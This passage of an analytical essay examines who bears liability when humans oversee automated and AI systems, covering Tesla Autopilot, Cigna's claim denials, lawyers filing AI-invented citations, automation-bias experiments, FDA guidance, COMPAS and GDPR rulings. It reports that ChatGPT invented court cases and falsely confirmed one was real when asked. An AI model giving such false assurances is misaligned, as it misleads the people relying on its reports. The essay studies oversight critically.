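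Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the Benavides verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to roughly $130 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, adds that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 over crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, but that an independent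 researcher had recovered. A driver who wants to prove what a car did may depend on records the manufacturer holds.

Federal regulators have concentrated on whether Tesla's controls keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more alerts and checks to Autopilot, and a few months later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the changes had worked. By July 2026 the agency had also escalated an inquiry into how Tesla's systems perform in poor visibility to the last stage before a possible recall. The inquiry covered 3.2 million vehicles.

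### Cigna's doctors

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to be involved in that decision. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, published by the news organisation ProPublica, that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of procedures Cigna would cover for it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor for sign-off. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

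Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software with no AI, that it covered routine, inexpensive tests, and that it ran after patients had received care, so it did not stop anyone from getting treatment.

This is a reasonable defence of the software. If a test is never appropriate for a given diagnosis, reading the whole file may add nothing. But in that case the doctor's click only creates a record that a doctor approved the refusal. When the file does matter, because the patient has an unusual history or somebody entered the wrong code, 1.2 seconds is too short to find out. The patient may then have to pay the bill. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would probably have left most of the mistakes uncorrected.

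It is less clear whether a Cigna doctor could have insisted on reading the files. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that she kept finding errors in files prepared by the company's nurses, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one case a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She said her managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job unless she sped up. Cigna replied that it does not let doctors rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and that it expects thorough, independent reviews.

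Day described requests for approval before treatment, which she reviewed one at a time, so her account is only indirect evidence about PxDx. Still, it shows why a formal power to refuse may mean little. Day could reject a nurse's recommendation, but each check took time, and she said the company measured her on speed.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that approving refusals in bulk does not count as one. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. UnitedHealth, another insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), that case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

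These lawsuits target the insurers, so Cigna's doctors have not become liability sinks. Their sign-off instead made a sorting program's output look like a medical judgement, which made the refusal harder for a patient to question. That comes close to agency laundering, though Cigna would deny that it hid its own part in the decisions.

Several states have since tightened their laws. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred insurers from leaving refusals to AI. A 2025 Texas law stops insurers from using automated systems to make such refusals. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

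Arizona's wording addresses the problem at Cigna most directly, because a rule that requires only a doctor's approval can produce more 1.2-second reviews. But a doctor can also complete an individual review with a quick click. To know whether the law has changed anything, regulators would need to check review times or have other doctors re-examine a sample of refusals.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

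Lawyers in American federal courts have to sign the documents they file. This sign-off certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law they cite, and judges can punish them if they have not. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly signed documents that cite court decisions invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such incidents, had recorded more than a thousand worldwide by 2026, many involving people without a lawyer.

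The best-known early case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. When Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, the reply was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, but he did not object to lawyers using AI.

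Blaming these lawyers is easier to defend than blaming Vasquez or a Cigna doctor. They were trained to read and check cases, had access to a library or database, and could leave out any citation they could not find. They also did not have to stay alert for hours in case something went wrong. They could check a citation at any time before the deadline, whereas a driver who looks away at the wrong moment cannot go back.

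Checking is also much easier than writing the brief, as with the highlighted path through a maze. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists in a minute or two. Establishing that a real case supports the argument takes longer, so missing a subtle misreading is more excusable than citing a case that doesn't exist.

Judges have also distinguished between lawyers on the same case. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in one filing did not exist. The court fined the lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's own AI tool $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. It fined two colleagues, whose signatures were on the filing but who had not checked it, $1,000 each. The penalties roughly matched each person's contribution to the error, and a signature alone was enough for a fine.

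In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a filing with invented citations and other errors. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. The firm said that it had rules and training on AI use, but that its lawyers had not followed the rules and a separate citation review had also missed the errors.

The firm therefore had a warning, a policy and a second check, and all three failed. If lawyers do not have time to follow a policy, it may mainly let the firm say afterwards that an employee broke the rules.

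Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, and a junior lawyer needs five minutes to find each one and confirm that it supports the argument. Checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes. If a partner hands over the draft an hour before the deadline, the junior lawyer can check only 12. The junior lawyer should still say that 28 remain unchecked, but may reasonably fear the partner's reaction. The partner is in a much better position to refuse, and could ask the court for more time or cut the weaker citations.

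Pressure like this moves some of the blame from the junior lawyer to the partner and the firm, and it gives the person who signed much less of an excuse. American professional rules already require senior lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise meet their duties. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one law firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to another, K&L Gates, which used the material in a brief without checking it. The court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and chose not to penalise any individual lawyer. That seems right for an error that passed through several hands, because only the firms could make sure that one particular person did the checking.

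The developers of the AI tools paid nothing in these cases. This is easier to accept for invented citations than it would be for a wrong insulin dose, because a lawyer can find an invented citation before it does any harm.

| | Information | Time and means to check | Power to refuse | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Training on the system's limits and a phone ban | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver, but little support for staying attentive | Could brake, but did not set the crew size or choose the safety systems | Operator got probation; Uber settled with the family and faced no charges |
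| Tesla in Key Largo | Clear notices, undercut by marketing | Could watch the road, but weak monitoring of attention | Could switch Autopilot off or brake | Driver settled; Tesla owes $243 million, subject to appeal |
| Cigna's PxDx | A list of mismatches, with the files unopened | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | Doubtful, given one doctor's account of pressure for speed | Patients risked the bills; Cigna faces a lawsuit |
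| Lawyers' invented citations | Widely reported risk and a duty to check | Minutes per citation, unless the firm allowed too little time | Could remove a citation or ask for more time; harder for juniors | Lawyers and firms paid fines or costs, or apologised |

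## The case for holding the overseer responsible

A lawyer who files an invented case could have found the error in a minute or two, so it seems fair that the lawyer pays for it. Supporters of overseer liability think much the same applies to doctors, drivers and anyone else with the last word over an AI system. Their best argument has four premises:

1. The overseer had notice that the system could be wrong.
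2. The overseer had the means to act on that notice.
3. Of everyone involved, the overseer could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.
4. Overseers who are liable for errors will take more care to catch them.

The first two premises support the claim that liability is fair, and the last two that it is useful. The third comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider".

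Suppose a system recommends a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The hospital has told the doctor that the system does not read kidney results, and the doctor can open those results with one click. The developer has never seen the patient and could prevent the error only by connecting the system to every hospital's laboratory records. If the doctor doesn't check the results, it is hard to see who else should be held responsible. If doctors expect to be held responsible, more of them will probably check.

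### Professional independence, drug labels and someone to answer

Doctors generally want to make the final decision. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI must stay in a "supportive role", as Advisory Board (2026) reports. Most of the German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice, said that responsibility for clinical decisions stayed with the physician. Doctors arguably have to accept liability to keep that independence. A developer that had to pay for every bad outcome would want control over the decisions, perhaps by making its system harder to override. This is a good reason not to put all the liability on developers, but it doesn't show that doctors' judgement is independent in practice. Three of the trainees recalled cases where an AI's output had almost swayed them.

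Under the learned-intermediary rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The rule exists because the doctor can weigh the drug's risks against what they know about the patient, and because the patient cannot get the drug without a prescription. Both reasons seem to apply to a hospital's insulin system, so a developer could argue that it has to tell only doctors about the system's weaknesses.

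The rule helps developers less than it first appears to. It directs the warning to the doctor, but a maker that warns the doctor inadequately can still be liable to the patient. It also doesn't make the doctor liable whenever a properly labelled drug causes harm, because a doctor who prescribed it reasonably is not negligent. And a drug label sets out doses, the patients who should not take the drug, and the side effects seen in trials, which is far more than a line about possible mistakes. A developer that wants similar protection should supply similar information.

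Marketing can also weaken the rule. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a drug maker that had advertised a contraceptive directly to consumers rely on it.

The person harmed may also need a human who has to answer for what happened. Many participants in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, wanted a doctor to assess the images independently as well as check that the AI's output was plausible. Baum and colleagues defend a duty to answer even without fault, which gives this kind of demand a philosophical basis. The duty falls on the person who directs an AI agent, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

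In a hospital, the manager who chose the system and decided how long doctors get to review its output may have had a better opportunity to prevent harm than the doctor who ticked the box. Explaining what happened and paying compensation are also separate duties, so the doctor could explain to the patient while the hospital or developer pays.

### Whether notice is enough

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate. Six times, the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted.

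The students followed the wrong advice 3.92 times out of six on average and caught about 35% of the errors. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. The students underestimated the aid, judging its directives right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So they believed the notice and still followed most of the wrong advice. They were also busy keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, much as a doctor has other patients to see.

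The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so an employer would have good reason to install it. But an employer should not assume that a general warning will make people catch the errors that remain.

### Whether doctors can act on it

Lawton and colleagues doubt that doctors can act on such notice. A doctor who gets a single recommendation can accept it or decide without the AI. Deciding first and then comparing answers helps only when the doctor and the AI agree. If they disagree, the doctor still has to choose between their own judgement and that of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

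Doctors remain the easiest people to sue. A patient who sues the developer needs expensive experts to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital usually pays for its employee's negligence, so the patient can expect to be paid. The hospital's liability still depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. Doctors are easier to sue whether or not they were well placed to prevent the harm.

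Lawton and colleagues also point out that doctors can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. Doctors often learn from such incidents, but if nobody can explain the AI's error, the only lesson may be to stop using the AI.

A 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, by the management scholars Shefali Patil and Christopher Myers and a co-author, argues that hospitals expect doctors to know when to trust a system they cannot inspect, and to answer for the result either way. Myers called this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). In Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025), he compared it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The viewpoint recommends training, feedback on past decisions and clearer laws.

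The comparison with pilots goes too far. Pilots can be responsible for flying a plane they could not design, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They need to know when the plane or drug is likely to fail. So opacity alone does not make the second premise false, but it does when the doctor also has no other sign that this particular recommendation is wrong.

Lawton and colleagues suggest designs that would give doctors more information. For example, a system could predict blood-test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could weigh these predictions together. The researchers think doctors should feel much more comfortable accepting liability for a decision made this way. The developer would still be responsible for faulty predictions.

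### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose each recommendation has a 2% chance of causing €100,000 of harm, so the expected loss is €2,000. The developer can halve the risk with a design fix that costs €400 per recommendation. The hospital can have a doctor review each recommendation for €100. The table shows the total expected cost of precautions and remaining harm if the review catches 80%, 40% or 10% of errors. It ignores the cost of false rejections.

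| Precautions taken | Review catches 80% | Review catches 40% | Review catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Design fix only | €1,400 | €1,400 | €1,400 |
| Review only | €500 | €1,300 | €1,900 |
| Both | €700 | €1,100 | €1,400 |

If the review catches 80% of errors, the cheapest option is to review and skip the fix. The hospital should bear the loss, because that gives it a strong reason to spend €100 on a review that prevents €1,600 of harm. If the developer bore the loss instead, it would buy the fix and the hospital might not review, at a total cost of €1,400.

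If the review catches only 10%, the developer should bear the loss, since it would then spend €400 on the fix to avoid €1,000 of harm. If the law or a contract shields the developer from liability, the fix would save it nothing, so it skips the fix. The hospital still pays for the review, which saves it €200. The total cost is €1,900, or €500 more than necessary, and harm follows 1.8% of recommendations instead of 1%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, close to the 10% assumed here.

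At 40%, both precautions are worth taking. If the two sides split the loss, the developer has a reason to buy the fix only if it bears at least two thirds of the loss, and the hospital has a reason to review only if it bears at least a quarter. A 70/30 split would work, but a court could rarely calculate the shares that precisely. It could more easily ask whether each side skipped a precaution that was worth its cost.

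Contract prices can restore the developer's incentive to make the fix. In the 10% case, the fix would save a hospital that bears the loss €900 per recommendation. The hospital could therefore pay between €400 and €900 extra per recommendation, and both sides would gain. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will tend to agree on the efficient precaution, wherever the law first places the loss. A promise by the developer to cover the hospital's losses would have a similar effect.

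This works only if the hospital knows about the flaw, can tell whether the developer has fixed it, and has enough bargaining power. It also fails if the doctor bears the loss personally, because the hospital then saves nothing by paying for a better system and the doctor has no contract with the developer. Harmed patients, who may never recover their full losses, are also not part of the bargain.

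For some tasks, human review may do more harm than good. In a 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone outperforms doctors at a task, having a doctor review its work tends to make outcomes worse (Physicians Practice, 2026). The co-authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health-AI company (Advisory Board), so they have an interest in the conclusion. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. If that holds for a task, the doctor is not the cheapest cost avoider. A hospital might still want a review that slightly lowers average accuracy if it catches the rare errors that do the most damage.

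### Whether liable overseers take more care

There is a good theoretical reason to expect liability to increase checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

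If the effort is worth €2 and the reward and penalty add up to €20, the last term is 0.1, so the person will defer even when their own answer is up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. Raising the stakes to €200 cuts that margin to one point. Liability raises the penalty, so it should reduce overreliance, although some margin will remain as long as thinking takes effort. But higher stakes do not help someone whose own judgement is no better than the AI's.

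Experiments suggest that the kind of accountability matters. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick held students accountable for different parts of a simulated flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. Accountability for response speed or for the joystick task did not have this benefit. An insurer that measures its doctors on speed may therefore be holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

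Later tests are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified friendly and enemy forces with help from an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the more reliable one, but not if they were held accountable.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested wording closer to that of a sign-off. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard that had misjudged three of the ten candidates for each job. One group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. That group felt more responsible than the control group but did not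 check significantly more.

Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. In the first of two tasks, they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the control group. Warning people about the risk of errors increased checking more than telling them who was responsible. The warned group did not choose better applicants, though they rated their own decisions more highly. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement.

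Employers can hold people accountable for how they reach a decision or for how it turns out. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments and found that neither approach worked better overall. Outcome accountability worked better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones, but results varied widely even among complex tasks and among simple ones. None of the tasks involved overseeing AI. The paper also lists identical group sizes (207 and 215) for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error and could have distorted the averages.

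Rewards can also produce the appearance of checking. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help. Some got a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves, while others got a larger one only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
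| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonus on every image cut direct acceptance by about three quarters and slightly reduced accuracy. Many people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer. Some of them may have agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money. A hospital that rewarded doctors for recording independent reviews could easily get the same result. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people tended to outperform the AI, raising accuracy from about 50% to 57%. It also made the work more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer images.

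Liability is a blunter incentive than any of these. A lawsuit may come years after the decision or not at all, and the hospital or an insurer usually pays, although the doctor's reputation and licence may still suffer. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites an earlier review which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide but do not know who will judge them. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects last. Doctors can guess fairly well what a jury will think, since mock jurors tend to be harsher on doctors who overrule an AI. Liability may therefore make doctors agree with the system more often without checking it more carefully.

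### Explanations and defensive medicine

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) think good explanations can solve this problem. They worry about defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to do what is best for the patient. They compare an "Oracle", which gives its conclusion without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains itself as precisely as another doctor would.

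A doctor who rejects the Oracle's advice bears the full liability if it was right. A doctor who follows wrong advice can share the liability with the manufacturer. If the doctor's share is *s*, a doctor who cares only about liability should follow the Oracle whenever the chance that it is right exceeds

s / (1 + s).

A doctor who would bear 30% of the loss from following a wrong recommendation should follow the Oracle when it is more than about 23% likely to be right. For a doctor who would bear the whole loss, the threshold is 50%. Wei and colleagues apply these thresholds to the system's general accuracy, which makes the pressure to agree look stronger than it is. A doctor who has good evidence that a particular recommendation is wrong should use a much lower probability that it is right.

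They argue that with the AI Colleague, the doctor should be liable for accepting wrong advice as well as for rejecting right advice, because the explanation lets the doctor tell them apart. Agreeing with the system then no longer protects the doctor, so a reasonably diligent doctor does better by assessing each case. They measure explainability and diligence on scales from 0 to 1. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the diligence a doctor needs to do better by assessing cases independently falls from 0.81 to 0.5 as explainability rises from 0.5 to 1.

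This result depends heavily on how they define the doctor's ability to catch errors:

detection rate = diligence × AI accuracy × explainability.

In this model, better explanations raise detection by assumption. In experiments, explanations have often made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also notes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that most explanation methods present systems as more interpretable than they are. The model also assumes that detection rises with the AI's accuracy, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

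Wei and colleagues would, however, hold the manufacturer solely liable if an explanation did not match how the system reached its conclusion and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. This safeguard is sensible, but somebody would have to prove the mismatch, and the manufacturer controls most of the evidence. An explanation can also match how the system reached its conclusion and still give the doctor no way to check the answer.

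They add that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy, because explainability shifts responsibility to the doctor. If courts accepted their rule without testing the explanations, a manufacturer could shift responsibility with an explanation panel that helps nobody. Their argument is much stronger for explanations that have improved detection in tests with doctors.

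### When the case succeeds

The case for holding an overseer liable succeeds when the overseer knew something specific enough to act on, had the time and authority to act, and would probably have caught the error with a reasonably careful check. The doctor who was told that the system ignores kidney results meets these conditions if the hospital allowed time to look. A doctor who ticked a box below a plausible recommendation, with no sign that anything was wrong, does not meet them.

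If doctors miss errors because they don't bother to look, liability may lead them to catch 80% of errors instead of 10%. But liability only changes who pays when doctors lack the time or information to catch errors. A developer or hospital that relies on human review should therefore have to show that doctors working under normal conditions catch a good share of errors, for example by planting some, since a doctor can't run that test alone.

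Holding the overseer liable also shouldn't excuse the developer from precautions that are still worth taking. Where review catches 40% of errors, the €400 fix prevents another €600 of harm, even if every doctor reviews properly.

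## Laws that reward or block the transfer of blame

Developers and hospitals rarely have to prove that human review works before they rely on it. Under several laws, adding an explanation or a human step changes a system's legal status even if it doesn't help anyone catch more errors. Other laws keep the company responsible even if an overseer failed to stop the harm.

### Software that a doctor can check

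In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

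The fourth criterion makes a system's legal status depend partly on its explanation. Two systems could give identical advice, and only the one that adequately explained the basis for it would avoid regulation as a device.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA recommends what developers should provide to meet the criterion.

| What the developer should provide | Where it can appear |
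|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Software or labelling |
| The inputs it needs and how good they must be | Software or labelling |
| How the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results | Software or labelling |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | The software's output |

A developer could follow the first three recommendations with a manual that no doctor opens. The criterion depends on what the software is intended to do, and the FDA sets no minimum for how many doctors must read the material, understand it or catch errors with it. The agency mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". The fourth recommendation is more demanding, because an on-screen message that a kidney result is missing could help a doctor catch an error immediately. The FDA also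 wants plain language, with the most relevant information first. Labelling that doctors never read could still influence what hospitals buy.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure and smoking history can avoid FDA oversight, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The agency used to treat urgency as part of the third criterion, as Faruq and Deoras (2026), two of its officials, explained in a webinar. By moving it to the fourth, the agency at least recognises that nobody can review advice without time. But Covington, a law firm, points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A doctor in a crowded clinic may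 also have only one minute for a decision that could medically wait a week, yet in its examples of exempt software the FDA assumes a user with "sufficient time and training".

A system that recommends insulin may or may not count as a medical device, depending on its data and recommendations. Blood-sugar tests in the patient's record are ordinary medical information, but the FDA treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a "pattern", so software that analyses them is a device. Software that gives a single specific recommendation also fails the third criterion, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate.

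The exemption makes sense for simple tools. A reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test is based on a published guideline, and a doctor can see within seconds whether the guideline applies. Regulating these reminders would cost a lot and prevent little harm. The exemption makes less sense for statistical models, because a doctor can read how a developer trained and tested a model and still have no way to check whether its advice about a particular patient is right.

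Exempting software from device regulation does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. A developer who has documented the basis for its software's recommendations can more easily argue that the doctor should have caught the error. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most thorough form of approval shields a device's maker from many claims under state law. Exempt software cannot get this protection, but most developers lose little because few AI systems go through that form of approval.

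### Written cautions for judges

A Wisconsin court made warnings a condition for using COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2013 the state charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores at sentencing and gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because the program's workings were a trade secret.

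The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a score must also carry five written cautions:

- the company has kept its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
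- nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

Here the judge is the overseer, and the cautions are warnings about the system. They let courts keep using a secret score by making judges responsible for taking its faults into account. Loomis's judge had never seen these cautions. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

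*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, predicted that the cautions would make little difference. The cautions do not indicate how serious the criticisms are, although one analysis, which the company disputed, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. A judge who cannot see how the program weighs its inputs also cannot tell how much to discount the result. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that the court had not understood COMPAS well and "needed all the help it could get". She wanted judges to explain how they had assessed a program's strengths and weaknesses each time they used it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a lenient sentence much less likely.

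In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the cautions. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The cautions changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Simpler wording did not help, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

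Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, finally made people follow the program less, but mostly when it was closer to the truth.

These were laypeople deciding on bail, so trained judges might use the cautions better when sentencing. Nobody appears to have measured whether sentences in Wisconsin changed after 2016. The scores do seem to affect real decisions. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* compares more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, introduced COMPAS. People with low scores were much less likely to be locked up than similar people had been before its introduction, and people with high scores were much more likely. That could mean better decisions if the scores are sound, but it makes it hard to believe that judges treat the scores as a minor detail.

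### When a human decision still counts as automated

European data protection law gives organisations a different reason to add a human. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that wants to avoid the rule can have an employee approve each decision and argue that the decisions are no longer "solely" automated.

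The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made shifting blame harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman the court called OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked what data SCHUFA held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

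The German court that referred the case noticed that if only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not have the information. Each company could then send OQ to the other for an explanation.

According to the National Law Review, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the involvement of a human at the bank did not take the agency outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Hamburg data protection authority thought the ruling also mattered for other AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. In *Dun & Bradstreet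 Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that companies cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets.

Examining how far a decision follows a score is clearly better than asking whether a person was present. But agreement rates, like approval rates, do not show whether anyone checked, and a bank could lower its rate by having employees overrule a few scores at random. The CJEU also did not define "strongly". When an exception based on contract or consent permits an automated decision, the required safeguards include a right to human intervention, so the quality of the human review matters again.

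### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all of them depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

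Green thinks the policies are worse than useless because the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems, making governments willing to adopt algorithms they would otherwise consider too unreliable or unfair. For example, an agency might be unwilling to let an error-prone program cut off people's benefits by itself, but willing to buy it if an official has to approve each cut. When the program makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

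Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency relied on human oversight, it would also have to present evidence that people could provide it. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Officials do sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Unlike many overseers, they had their own information from the calls and the families' records. Green could easily accept this finding, since he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, but it counts against assuming that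 oversight always fails.

Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses their benefits may reasonably want to put their case to a person, even if that person would rarely change the outcome. This supports a right to a hearing, but it doesn't make a flawed algorithm safer.

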